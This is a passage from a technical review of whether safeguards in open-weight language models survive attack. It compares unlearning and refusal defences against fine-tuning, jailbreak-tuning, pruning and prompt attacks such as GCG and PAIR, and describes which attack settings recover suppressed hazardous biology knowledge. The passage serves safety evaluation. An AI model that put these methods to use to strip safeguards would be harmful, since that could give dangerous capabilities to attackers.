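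Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated three of the original attacks on the official TAR model with the original code, running each attack five times and changing only the random seed. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and the third raised the biology score to about 45%. Those figures fell within the range of the new runs, so the original report was accurate. But for all three attacks, the highest score in the five runs exceeded 60%, close to the model's score before unlearning.

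An attacker can easily repeat a run. If each run has a one in five chance of success, ten runs give an 89% chance of at least one success.

Qi, Wei and colleagues also investigated why some runs failed. In the first few steps, the gradients became extremely large and the loss rose sharply, which probably damaged the model before training could recover the knowledge. A schedule that began with much smaller updates avoided most of the spike, and the attack then worked reliably. Tamirisa and colleagues had chosen entropy to avoid a defence that worked only in the first few steps, yet the finished model seems to have relied on a similar defence.

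This may also explain why LoRA broke TAR when some full-parameter attacks did not, even though LoRA gives the attacker less freedom. Training usually starts with *B* at zero, so the correction is tiny at first and the weights can't jump far. This is a guess that none of these studies tested.

Training on the retain set alone also restored most of the biology score. An earlier version of the TAR model scored near 25% in the standard test but above 45%, without any retraining, when the testers put the questions in Llama 3's chat format and extracted the answers from its free-form replies. The later version fixed this but reacted to harmless biology questions as if they were dangerous.

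Representation noising, or RepNoise, had similar problems. It pushes a model's activations on harmful material toward random noise, and its developers reported that the protected model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Their code always presented the examples in the same order. When Qi, Wei and colleagues shuffled them, the worst of five runs produced a model almost as harmful as an unprotected one at two of the three learning rates. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples also brought back much of the harmful behaviour.

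The team says these defences may still be useful because they could make attacks harder or prevent accidents. They recommend more specific claims about what a defence can resist, and give the example of a rating which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes.

### Stronger and longer attacks

Hossain and colleagues rebuilt seven defences, including TAR, and applied each to three models with about eight billion weights. They then attacked these models, searching over settings as they had with harmless text. None of the defences withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful.

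The defences Booster, RSN-Tune, contrastive representation learning and SDD left average harmfulness after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended score on two of the models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct but had no effect on the other two models. CTRL and T-Vaccine badly damaged the Llama models, cutting their MMLU-Pro scores from 0.38–0.46 to below 0.10, yet attackers could still raise harmfulness to at least 0.70.

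Several of these defences were designed for weaker attackers, and Hossain and colleagues had used the default settings from the original papers. For a fairer comparison, they tuned Booster and a version of TAR against a short attack in which only 2% of the training data was harmful. Booster then reduced Qwen3-8B's harmfulness after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07, and TAR reduced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's from 0.39 to 0.22. This protection could help a fine-tuning service whose customers' data contains a little harmful material. However, every tuned model still reached a harmfulness of at least 0.82 after the full-strength LoRA attack.

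Zloczower and colleagues changed only the length of the attack. They applied six defences to four models, then fine-tuned each model for three passes through 9,000 harmful examples. With three learning rates, this gave 72 runs on defended models. They measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT at 21 points in each run, along with general ability. *TamperTest*, a framework for testing open-weight models, also tests a model throughout fine-tuning, not only before and after.

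All 72 runs made the model more harmful. Most of the models started near zero, so a small rise means little, and the smallest was only 0.022. But the average rise was 0.372, and on Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, almost level with the undefended one at 0.528. Most of the defences didn't delay the rise much either, since harmfulness usually rose during the first pass through the data, as it did without a defence.

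The one combination that held was Zephyr-7B defended with VAA, which trains a model to stay safe under small changes to its weights. Harmfulness stayed below 0.07 in every run, but the defended model was much less capable from the start, averaging 0.425 on four tests of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 0.664 for the undefended model. On Qwen3-8B, harmfulness reached 0.363 despite VAA, but general ability fell from 0.455 to 0.255 by the end of the run, so the model would be of little use to an attacker.

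Zloczower and colleagues attribute the failures to the narrow range of attacks that each of the fifteen defences assumes, such as a small change to the weights or a short simulated attack. Further training can take the model outside that range. The researchers tested only six of the fifteen, with one random seed per run, so another defence might do better. They also didn't test attacks that don't use fine-tuning, such as removing the refusal direction.

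These results help explain a discrepancy. Papers introducing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but according to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite, independent testers say the best defences withstand several hundred.

### Simulating longer attacks

If short simulated attacks are the weakness, a developer could simulate longer ones. TAR would make this very expensive, because it runs a new attack for every change to the defended model. PATCHER, an algorithm introduced in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), runs an attack of several hundred steps and records the total change in the weights, **δ**. It then uses the same **δ** for up to 1,000 steps of defensive training, which minimise

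α · *L*(θ + **δ**) + (1 − α) · *L*(θ),

where *L* is the loss on safe answers to harmful requests. The model therefore learns to answer safely both as it is and after the attack. The recorded change goes out of date as the model changes, but slowly enough to remain useful. Reusing it for 500 steps gave about the same protection as reusing it for 200, while 1,000 steps gave somewhat less.

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B and full-parameter fine-tuning. In the standard attack, 200 of the 1,000 training examples were harmful and the rest were mathematics problems. The table compares PATCHER with ordinary safety training after attacks that used harmful examples from three sources.

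| Source of harmful examples | AdvBench, ordinary training (%) | AdvBench, PATCHER (%) | HEx-PHI, ordinary training (%) | HEx-PHI, PATCHER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 56.0 | 18.2 | 58.6 | 26.5 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 70.4 | 37.1 | 66.6 | 47.8 |
| Toxic-DPO | 76.1 | 71.4 | 71.1 | 57.3 |

PATCHER worked best when the attacker's examples came from BeaverTails, which also supplied its simulated attacks. When the examples came from Toxic-DPO, it made little difference on AdvBench. Since a real attacker can use any data, the Toxic-DPO result may be the better guide to PATCHER's value. Protection also weakened as the attacker's dataset grew, and simulating attacks beyond about 300 steps brought diminishing returns.

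The defence is practical to train, taking 1.55 to 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training, and the model could still learn mathematics from later fine-tuning. It also lowered the success of GCG from 53.5% to 15.0% and of PAIR from 95.5% to 53.5%. In the same comparison, TAR did worse than ordinary safety training, scoring 91.2% on AdvBench after the BeaverTails attack. PATCHER's developers ran this comparison themselves, and such results can change a lot when other researchers repeat them, as TAR's did.

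### Removing the knowledge before training

A few steps of fine-tuning can't uncover something a model never learned. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without texts on dual-use biology. They filtered out these texts in two stages. The first stage searches for terms from a blocklist, which a language model compiled from the WMDP forget set. Documents with at least two of the terms go to a small classifier, which judges whether the content is hazardous.

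The search cleared about 92% of the documents using very little computation, so the classifier had to process only the rest. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. In the strictest version, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the classifier and deleted everything the search had flagged, about 8% of the main training data.

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. They were more than ten times as resistant as models protected by the best methods applied after training, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities. Filtering could still have damaged the models' knowledge of legitimate biology close to the filtered subject, where deleting documents for containing words such as "pathogen" would be most likely to do harm.

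Ten samples of harmless text restored most of the score that the RMU model had lost through unlearning, whereas an attacker facing a filtered model has to find hazardous texts and train the model on them. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that the 10,000 training steps cost only about $200, and its author knew of no rigorous study of how resistance changes with a model's size. The 300 million tokens were less than a thousandth of the 550 billion used in the original training, so a determined attacker could train on far more.

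Filtering doesn't stop a model from using hazardous information that someone puts in the prompt or that a search tool retrieves. Circuit breaking added some protection against this, but no defence in the study withstood an attacker who combined fine-tuning with retrieved information. Filtering also comes too late for models that already exist. It works better for knowledge found in recognisable documents than for general skills that can be used harmfully, such as persuasion or programming, because removing those skills would make the model less useful.

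### Developers' own worst-case tests

Since no defence reliably survives fine-tuning, a developer can estimate how dangerous a model would be without its safeguards. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI did this before releasing its gpt-oss open-weight models in 2025, by fine-tuning gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The fine-tuning tried to add skills the model lacked as well as remove refusals, as a well-funded attacker might.

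Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its high-risk threshold in both areas. It was at most slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models.

The test gives a much better estimate of the risk than the released model's refusals would, but like any search for the worst case, it gives only a lower bound on that risk. OpenAI had a commercial interest in the outcome, although it also had more expertise and computing power than most attackers. The comparison with other open-weight models measures only the added risk, which can look small at every release even as the total grows. Because a developer can't recall weights people have already downloaded, the estimate would have to hold against fine-tuning methods that nobody had invented when OpenAI ran the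 test.

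## How strong the methods are when tested side by side

Success rates from separate papers are hard to compare because each paper uses its own models, requests and judges. Che and colleagues avoided much of this problem in 2025 by running prompt attacks and model manipulations on the same models and scoring them on the same tests. In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues did the same for nine manipulations. In both studies, the strongest manipulations fine-tuned the model on text chosen to undo its safety training. The size of fine-tuning's lead depends partly on how much effort went into the other attacks.

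### Sixty-five models and one score

Che and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, all aimed at dual-use biology: gradient difference, RMU, RMU with latent adversarial training, RepNoise, ELM, representation rerouting, TAR and PB&J. PB&J ("pullback and project") learns projections of the activations that do as much damage as possible on the forget set and as little as possible elsewhere. They saved each model at eight evenly spaced points during training, which gave 64 models, and added the official TAR model as the 65th. They put the 64 on Hugging Face, so anyone can repeat the tests.

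Each model underwent five attacks that change the prompt and six that change the model. Every attack had to be universal and fit in a single message. The attacker tuned prompts and perturbations on 64 questions held back from WMDP-Bio. For fine-tuning, the attacker used passages of text instead of questions and tried several settings.

An unlearning method can get a low biology score simply by ruining the model, so the study needed a measure that also counts the damage. If *M* is the original model and *M*′ the unlearned one, the unlearning score is

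*S* = ([*W*(*M*) − *W*(*M*′)] − [*U*(*M*) − *U*(*M*′)]) / [*W*(*M*) − 0.25],

where *W* is accuracy on WMDP-Bio, 0.25 is the accuracy of guessing, and *U* is general ability. *U* is a weighted average of three tests. MMLU and AGIEval, which are both multiple-choice, count for a quarter each. MT-Bench, which grades longer answers, counts for half because it is the only one that measures fluency. The original model scores 0, and a model that had to guess about biology but had lost nothing else would score 1.

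Representation rerouting did best, lowering WMDP-Bio accuracy from 0.70 to 0.26, a drop of 0.44. The original model scored 0.64 on MMLU, 0.41 on AGIEval and 0.78 on MT-Bench (divided by ten), for a general ability of 0.6525. The unlearned model scored 0.61, 0.44 and 0.76, for a general ability of 0.6425. General ability therefore fell by only 0.01, and the unlearning score was (0.44 − 0.01) / 0.45 = 0.96.

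TAR lowered biology accuracy nearly as much, by 0.42, but its MT-Bench score fell to 0.12, close to the minimum of 0.10. General ability fell by 0.38, so TAR's overall score was (0.42 − 0.38) / 0.45 = 0.09.

The score measures how well the suppression appears to work when a developer asks the model ordinary questions, without attacking it. Che and colleagues used the score to pick the best of the eight versions from each method.

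### How much of the lost accuracy came back

The table below gives the WMDP-Bio scores of those eight versions before and after the attacks. The original model scored 70%. The share restored is the gain from the best attack divided by the number of points lost to unlearning. Representation rerouting had lowered the score by 44 points, of which the best prompt restored 2 and the best manipulation restored 40.

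| Unlearning method | Unlearning score | Before attack (%) | After best prompt attack (%) | After best manipulation (%) | Share restored by prompt (%) | Share restored by manipulation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 0.96 | 26 | 28 | 66 | 5 | 91 |
| ELM | 0.95 | 24 | 38 | 71 | 30 | 102 |
| PB&J | 0.85 | 31 | 32 | 64 | 3 | 85 |
| RMU | 0.84 | 26 | 34 | 57 | 18 | 70 |
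| RepNoise | 0.78 | 29 | 30 | 65 | 2 | 88 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 0.73 | 32 | 39 | 64 | 18 | 84 |
| Gradient difference | 0.17 | 25 | 27 | 67 | 4 | 93 |
| TAR | 0.09 | 28 | 29 | 36 | 2 | 19 |

Attacks that change the model restored at least 70% of the lost accuracy for every unlearning method except TAR, while attacks that change the prompt restored at most 30%. For five of the unlearning methods, the best prompt attack raised accuracy by only one or two points. Those gains may be noise. With WMDP-Bio's 1,273 questions, the sampling error on a score near 26% is about 1.2 points, and the best of five attacks tends to look slightly better than it is.

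Che and colleagues also attacked the original model, which serves as a control. The best prompt raised its score from 70% to 75%, so a good prompt can add a few points even when nothing has been suppressed. The best manipulation raised it only to 71%. Fine-tuning on biology passages taught the original model almost nothing that the test measures, which suggests that the large gains on unlearned models came mainly from knowledge they already had. The control isn't decisive, because a model that has already learned the material in the passages can't gain much from training on it again.

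The TAR model could barely write a sentence, which makes its resistance less impressive. But poor fluency can't fully explain that resistance, because the gradient-difference model wrote about as badly, with an MT-Bench score of 0.13, and manipulation still took it from 25% to 67%. TAR's training against simulated attacks probably did make this kind of fine-tuning harder, though not impossible. Qi, Wei and colleagues got the official TAR model above 60% by repeating attacks with different random seeds.

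The figures for TAR are slightly inconsistent. In the table, the best manipulation gained 8 points, but Che and colleagues state that one of their nine fine-tuning runs gained more than 10. They averaged results from fine-tuning on the forget set and on the retain set, which may explain the difference. If so, the scores after manipulation understate the best single run for TAR and the other methods.

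### What the attacks cost

Che and colleagues counted how many forward and backward passes each attack ran through the model. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, according to *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026), so the last column counts each backward pass as two forward passes and gives the total.

| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes | Total, in forward passes |
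|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 5,120–25,600 | 10–50 | 5,140–25,700 |
| AutoPrompt | 2,560–12,800 | 10–50 | 2,580–12,900 |
| PAIR | 1,920 | 0 | 1,920 |
| BEAST | 630 | 0 | 630 |
| Human prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Embedding perturbation | 600 | 600 | 1,800 |
| Latent perturbation | 600 | 600 | 1,800 |
| Pruning | 224 | 0 | 224 |
| Fine-tuning, harmless or malicious | 1–16 | 1–16 | 3–48 |

By this count, even the smallest GCG search used about a hundred times as much computation as 16 steps of fine-tuning. That exaggerates the difference, because each fine-tuning pass processes more tokens. Ehghaghi and colleagues estimate the computation in a forward pass as 2*NL*, where *N* is the number of weights and *L* the number of tokens. A typical fine-tuning pass in the 2025 study handled eight passages of up to 512 tokens each, or up to about 4,100 tokens in total. In Ehghaghi and colleagues' experiments,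 a harmful request with a GCG suffix was about 100 tokens long.

If each GCG pass in the 2025 study handled one string of 100 tokens, the smallest search processed 512,000 tokens. Sixteen fine-tuning steps processed up to 66,000, or the equivalent of 197,000 after counting the backward passes. By this estimate, even the smallest GCG search took about three times as much computation as fine-tuning. Che and colleagues warn that the number of passes doesn't track computation exactly.

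The figure of 16 steps is also doubtful. The abstract presents it as a main finding, and the text says that every fine-tuning run on the unlearned models took at most 16 steps and used at most 128 examples. But the appendix lists four of the nine runs as using 400 examples, three of them for 50 steps, including the run on harmless Wikipedia text, and one for 25. Even the 25 may be too low, because one pass through 400 examples in batches of 16 takes 25 steps, and the settings specify two passes.

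Fifty steps would take about as much compute as the smallest GCG search, under the same assumption about string length. Some of the best scores after manipulation may have come from these longer runs, so they may not all show what 16 steps can do.

A different result supports the claim that unlearning is easy to undo. In one run, a single weight update on 64 passages of harmless biology from the retain set raised the WMDP-Bio score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. The passages contained at most 33,000 tokens and were not about the hazardous topics, so they could hardly have taught a model enough to double its score. The update used about a fifth as much compute as the smallest GCG search.

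### Nine models with refusal training

Che and colleagues repeated the comparison on refusal, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct and eight models that other people had already made from it. Hugging Face users had trained two of these to refuse more, and the developers of a third had taught it to refuse even after it has begun a harmful reply. Four others either had defences that also appeared in the unlearning experiments or served as controls for them: representation rerouting, latent adversarial training, the refusal-trained model that Sheshadri and colleagues used as a baseline, and the refusal version of TAR. The last model, Lexi-Uncensored, had been trained to comply with everything.

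The attacker fine-tuned each model on 16 or 64 examples of complying with harmful requests. These runs took between 2 and 16 steps, so the 16-step limit holds here. StrongREJECT graded the replies.

The attacks broke all eight models that were meant to refuse. On each one, the better of LoRA and full-parameter fine-tuning did more damage than the best of the five prompt attacks. Only Lexi-Uncensored did not follow this pattern, which is unsurprising because it had so little refusal left to remove.

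Cascade, the proprietary attack that holds a conversation with its target, did about as well as fine-tuning. Che and colleagues note that their model manipulations beat the single-message attacks but did not generally beat Cascade. So the advantage of manipulation over prompts is partly an advantage over short, fixed prompts. With only nine models, all from one family, the experiment can't show how often a conversation would close the gap.

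### TamperBench's ranking

Hossain and colleagues compared manipulations only with one another, but on a wider range of models. They tested 21 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. Some had not been trained to follow instructions, and five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defences.

Eight of the nine attacks were kinds of fine-tuning, and the other was an embedding attack. For all the fine-tuning attacks, the researchers used the same 40-trial search as for harmless text, with up to 1,024 training steps and a program that used the results of earlier trials to choose settings for later ones. They again kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than 10% of its MMLU-Pro score.

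That limit matters because an attack can easily make a model compliant by damaging its abilities. When Hossain and colleagues removed the limit, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B under full-parameter fine-tuning scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%. Such a model might agree to help with a weapon but could give little useful help. The limit is slightly imprecise because they measured MMLU-Pro on only 560 questions. For a model that scores 45%, the sampling error is about 2 points, compared with a permitted loss of 4.5 points.

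| Attack | What the attacker trains on | Average StrongREJECT score |
|---|---|---|
| Competing-objectives jailbreak-tuning | Harmful examples that claim an educational purpose | 0.84 |
| Full-parameter fine-tuning | Harmful examples | 0.82 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | Harmful examples | 0.81 |
| Backdoor jailbreak-tuning | Harmful examples with a fixed phrase added | 0.79 |
| Multilingual fine-tuning | Harmful examples translated into French | 0.76 |
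| Style-modulation jailbreak-tuning | Harmful examples that ask for a neutral style | 0.76 |

Jailbreak-tuning combines the two kinds of attack. The attacker adds a jailbreak prompt to the training examples so the model learns to comply with it. The version whose prompt claims an educational purpose was the strongest attack on 14 of the 21 models, although its average lead over plain fine-tuning is small. Che and colleagues did not test it.

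At least one attack took every model above 0.74. Fine-tuning on harmless text did less damage than the malicious attacks, and the embedding attack was comparatively mild on models with 7 to 8 billion weights.

A weak model scores lower on StrongREJECT even when it complies, because the score also depends on how specific and convincing its answers are. A low score therefore doesn't always mean that the model resisted. After the malicious attacks, Qwen3-0.6B-Base averaged 0.76 and Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 0.84. The smaller model scored lower because its answers were worse, as the two models refused about equally often (12% and 10% of the time).

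The scores also depend on the grader. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.85 across the malicious attacks when GPT-4o-mini was the grader, and 0.76 when the grader was a small model trained to imitate such grades. Most of the patterns stayed the same, but the 0.09 difference is larger than the gap between the first and sixth attacks in the table. Scores from two studies therefore shouldn't be compared to the second decimal place, even when both used StrongREJECT.

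### Why the embedding attack ranked low

The embedding attack is the clearest example of a method whose ranking depends partly on how it was tested. Schwinn and colleagues had succeeded on every request with it, in about a second each. Hossain and colleagues gave each fine-tuning attack 40 trials but ran the embedding attack with only one setting, taken from earlier work, because each run needed seven to eight times the resources of a fine-tuning attack.

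The best of many trials scores higher than a typical one. If scores were normally distributed across settings with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best of 40 would be about 0.2 above the average. The embedding attack's inventors had already picked a good setting, so its disadvantage was probably smaller than that. Still, the comparison doesn't establish how the attack would rank after an equal search of its settings.

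The compute this attack needs also depends on how many requests the attacker has. Fine-tuning takes a fixed amount of compute, *F*, after which the model answers any number of requests. An attack that optimises new vectors for each request takes *c* every time, so it uses less compute than fine-tuning only for fewer than *F*/*c* requests. This may explain why Schwinn and colleagues, who timed single requests, found this kind of attack fast, while Hossain and colleagues, who ran a whole benchmark, found it computationally demanding.

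The studies also used different amounts of training data. Che and colleagues fine-tuned refusal-trained models on at most 64 examples, while Hossain and colleagues used 1,350. In a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Hossain and colleagues found that increasing the number of harmful examples from 64 to 3,000 raised the best LoRA score from about 0.63 to about 0.7. That gain is fairly small for nearly 50 times as much data, but larger than the differences between the leading attacks.

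Finally, Hossain and colleagues chose the best settings with the same test they used to report the results, which favours the attacks with the most trials. The benchmark paper *HarmBench* (2024) guards against this by dividing its requests into 100 for developing attacks and 410 for the final test. A real attacker could search for the best settings in the same way, so the scores from Hossain and colleagues are a reasonable estimate of the danger, but they are less reliable for ranking the attacks.

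### Why PAIR and GCG change places

Even the ranking of the prompt attacks differs between studies. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) tested five attacks on ten models, running a separate attack for each request, and GCG beat PAIR on average. Ehghaghi and colleagues also ran a separate attack for each request, with up to ten steps per attack, but PAIR did at least as well as GCG on all nine models where they tested both.

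| Study | Model | GCG (%) | PAIR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boreiko and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 9 | 2 |
| Boreiko and colleagues | Vicuna-13B | 70 | 19 |
| Boreiko and colleagues | Average of ten models | 28 | 13 |
| Ehghaghi and colleagues | Tülu 3 8B | 54 | 79 |
| Ehghaghi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 73 | 97 |
| Ehghaghi and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 36 | 98 |

In ten steps, PAIR can write ten complete prompts, each with a new idea, while GCG can change at most ten tokens. With 128 candidates per step, GCG scores 1,280 strings, 0.5% of the number in Zou and colleagues' original runs. The test by Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore compares the attacks when they have very little computation, and PAIR is clearly better under that limit. On Qwen2.5-7B, PAIR needed an average of 39 trillion arithmetic operations per request to break half of the requests, while GCG needed 400 trillion.

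Boreiko and colleagues gave GCG a much longer search, but they also made all ten models harder to persuade by placing Meta's safety instructions for Llama 2 before every conversation. This may have hurt PAIR more than GCG, since PAIR relies on persuasion. On Vicuna-13B, Chao and colleagues had reported success rates of 88% for PAIR and 56% for GCG, whereas Boreiko and colleagues found 19% and 70%. The requests and judges also differed, so the instructions may not be the only reason.

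Success rates depend on the attack's budget, the model's set-up and the judge, so neither order is the true one. Ehghaghi and colleagues propose plotting success against the total computation spent, so that readers can see where one attack overtakes another. But this measure is also affected by model size. GCG needed 20 times as much computation to succeed on half of the requests against the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 as against the 0.5-billion-weight version. The larger model has about 14 times as many weights and needs about that much more computation to run, so most of the increase is due to its size rather than better safety training.

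### Whether the prompt attacks had a fair chance

In his 2025 talk summarizing the literature, Casper argued that changing the model is more effective at drawing out harmful capabilities than changing the prompt. The 2025 study supports this, but its rules made the prompt attacks weaker than they could have been.

The universal rule puts PAIR at the greatest disadvantage because PAIR normally tailors each prompt to one request. Che and colleagues also had to change BEAST. They put its tokens between the question and the answer choices, because if the tokens had come after the choices, the beam search could have leaked the choices into the suffix. The scores for PAIR and BEAST are therefore for modified versions of the attacks.

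For GCG, the requirement that attacks be universal may matter less than the number of search steps. Zou and colleagues' universal suffix for Llama-2 worked better than suffixes tuned to single requests, but they ran their search for 500 steps, while Che and colleagues' 2025 study used 10 to 50. Che and colleagues also attacked models with strings tuned on other models, and they generally included these transferred strings when averaging their GCG scores. A tester who wanted the worst case would keep only the most effective string for each model.

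The single-message rule also excludes longer conversations, which Cascade uses and which gave Li, Han and colleagues' human testers most of their successes.

Some unlearning methods also disrupt GCG in particular. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) explains how this happens with RMU. For hazardous text, RMU trains the early layers to produce activations close to a fixed vector, *c***u**, where **u** is a random direction and *c* a constant. The later layers then receive almost the same input whatever tokens the attacker adds, so the loss barely changes. Its gradient with respect to those tokens is close to zero or meaningless, so GCG can't use it to choose replacements. A failed GCG attack on such a model is therefore weak evidence that no working prompt exists.

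Łucki and colleagues found that good prompts do exist. They adapted GCG to unlearning by searching for a prefix that would stop the model from recognising the subject as hazardous. They also gave more weight to the loss on the earliest tokens of the prompt. They tuned the prefix on only six questions that the original Zephyr-7B answered correctly and the unlearned model got wrong. Like the prompts in the 2025 study, the prefix was universal. The table compares it with two manipulations. The original model scored 64.4% on WMDP-Bio.

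| WMDP-Bio score (%) | RMU | Negative preference optimisation | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before attack | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Adapted GCG prefix | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Targeted pruning | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
| Fine-tuning on five forget-set samples | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |

Against RMU, the adapted prefix restored 70% of the lost accuracy, while the best prompt attack in the 2025 study restored 18%. The studies used different models, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the prompt attacks did poorly against RMU mostly because they were designed for another purpose. Łucki and colleagues make this point about the study, describing its attacks as off-the-shelf and stressing the need to adapt attacks to the defence.

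Fine-tuning with only five samples was still the strongest attack in every column. Its lead over the prefix ranged from 1.4 points for negative preference optimisation to 8.5 for RMU. Even the larger lead is much smaller than the 23-point gap between the best prompt and the best manipulation of RMU in the 2025 study.

Pruning also works better when the attacker chooses which weights to remove for the purpose of the attack. Instead of using Wanda, Łucki and colleagues looked for weights that mattered for the forget set but not for general knowledge. Deleting just 0.9% of the RMU model's weights raised its score to 54.0%. Wanda's results therefore show the effect of ordinary compression, but they are a poor guide to how well pruning works as a deliberate attack.

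Another problem, at least for refusal, is that Che and colleagues left out a strong prompt attack that Boreiko and colleagues tested. It wraps the request in a handwritten template and then improves a suffix by random search, keeping changes that lower the loss. On Llama-3-8B, this attack succeeded on 95% of requests, compared with 9% for GCG and 2% each for BEAST and PAIR. When Boreiko and colleagues added a perplexity filter and adapted the attack to it, the rate was still 80%. Its suffixes were tuned to single requests, so it would have needed changes to meet the universal rule. But without it, the comparison can't show that Llama-3-8B's refusals are much harder to break with text than with fine-tuning.

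The 2025 study favoured prompt attacks in one respect, because they could be developed on 64 real WMDP-Bio questions in the same format as the test. The fine-tuning attacks had only passages of text, which in some runs contained no hazardous biology. Fine-tuning still did better on the unlearned models.

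## Whether manipulating a model predicts its weakness to prompts

Users of a closed model can only send it text, so a developer who tests the model by fine-tuning it needs a reason to think the results bear on prompts. Che and colleagues (2025) give three reasons. Prompts and manipulations of the model may exploit the same internal weaknesses, some manipulations work best on the same models as prompts do, and fine-tuning usually recovers at least as much suppressed capability as the best prompt.

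Each of these claims could be true without the others. If fine-tuning added 40 points to every model's score while prompts added between 1 and 14, fine-tuning would give a safe upper estimate for all the models but wouldn't show which was most vulnerable to prompts. A manipulation that always recovered half as much as the best prompt would predict the prompt's success perfectly but always underestimate it. Neither pattern would prove that the attacks used the same circuitry.

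### What the eleven attacks have in common

The main evidence for shared mechanisms comes from principal component analysis, a method for finding a few underlying patterns in a large table. Suppose a school recorded each pupil's marks in eleven subjects. If pupils who did well in one science did well in all of them, and the same was true of languages, two numbers per pupil, one for science and one for languages, would be enough to rebuild most of the table. Che and colleagues applied the method to a table with a row for each of their 65 unlearned models and a column for each of 11 attacks. Each entry was the number of points the attack added to the model's WMDP-Bio score.

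They subtracted each column's average and multiplied row *i* by √*S*<sub>i</sub>, where *S*<sub>i</sub> is that model's unlearning score, to give little weight to models ruined by unlearning. The first component of the resulting table *B* is the list of 11 numbers **v**, one per attack and whose squares sum to 1, that makes ‖*B***v**‖² as large as possible. Each later component maximizes the same quantity among directions at right angles to the earlier ones. The share of the variation that a component explains is its ‖*B***v**‖² divided by the sum of the squares of all entries in *B*.

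Three components explained 89% of the variation. If the attacks had been unrelated and equally variable, three would have explained about 27% in a large sample. Che and colleagues take this as a sign that the attacks exploit models through related mechanisms, and Casper called it at least some evidence of common circuitry.

But the gains probably varied more for some attacks than for others, and the study describes no adjustment for this. Suppose the gains from two fine-tuning attacks had a standard deviation of 15 points and the gains from the other nine had a standard deviation of 4. The total variance would be 2 × 225 + 9 × 16 = 594. Three components would then explain (225 + 225 + 16) / 594 = 78% of it, even if all 11 attacks were unrelated. These numbers are invented, but fine-tuning did raise scores far more than prompts did, and the first component mainly separates the two malicious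 kinds of fine-tuning from everything else.

Correlations avoid this problem because they don't depend on the size of the gains. A correlation of 1 means the gains from two attacks rise together in a straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relation. The prompt attacks correlated with one another at 0.78 to 0.97. Manipulations correlated less consistently and generally more weakly, both with one another and with prompt attacks.

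Some of this correlation may arise because most of the models are snapshots from eight training runs. An early snapshot has lost little of its knowledge, so no attack can restore much, while every attack has more to restore in a later one. That alone would make any two effective attacks correlate, even if they worked through different mechanisms. But it should also raise the correlations between prompts and manipulations, so it doesn't easily explain why those are weaker.

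In the main text, Che and colleagues infer from the three components that the attacks exploit related mechanisms, but in an appendix they attribute the weaker correlations to distinct mechanisms. Both interpretations could be partly right, since mechanisms can overlap without being identical. Success rates alone can't settle the question, because a poorly defended model may have several separate weaknesses, and attacks that exploit different ones would all succeed against it.

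They also grouped the attacks by hierarchical clustering, which starts with each of the 11 attacks in its own group and repeatedly joins those that succeed on the most similar models, until one group is left. Attacks with similar algorithms tended to join early. But pruning and harmless fine-tuning joined the prompt attacks that don't use gradients, and LoRA and full-parameter fine-tuning were less alike than prompt attacks and latent perturbations. Whether an attack changes the text or the weights therefore poorly predicts which models it will succeed on. Perhaps pruning and harmless fine-tuning only disturb a model, without steering it toward the hidden knowledge, and so work on models whose suppression is weak enough that simply rewording a prompt also works.

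### Equal damage by different routes

Comparing mechanisms directly requires looking inside the model. In *No Two Devils Alike*, Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) compared two fine-tuning attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat this way. One attack trained the model on ten harmful requests with compliant answers. The other used ten examples that gave the model a new identity and taught it to begin its replies by introducing itself. On a five-point scale of harmfulness, GPT-4 rated both attacked models at about 4.5 and the original close to 1.

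They divided refusal into three stages: recognising a harmful request, beginning to refuse, and completing the refusal without unsafe content. To study recognition, they built a probe for each layer to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones by the model's activations. In the original model, the probes worked well from about layer 14 to the end. After the model was trained on harmful answers, the probes did much worse beyond layer 19, but after the identity attack they worked almost as well as in the original model.

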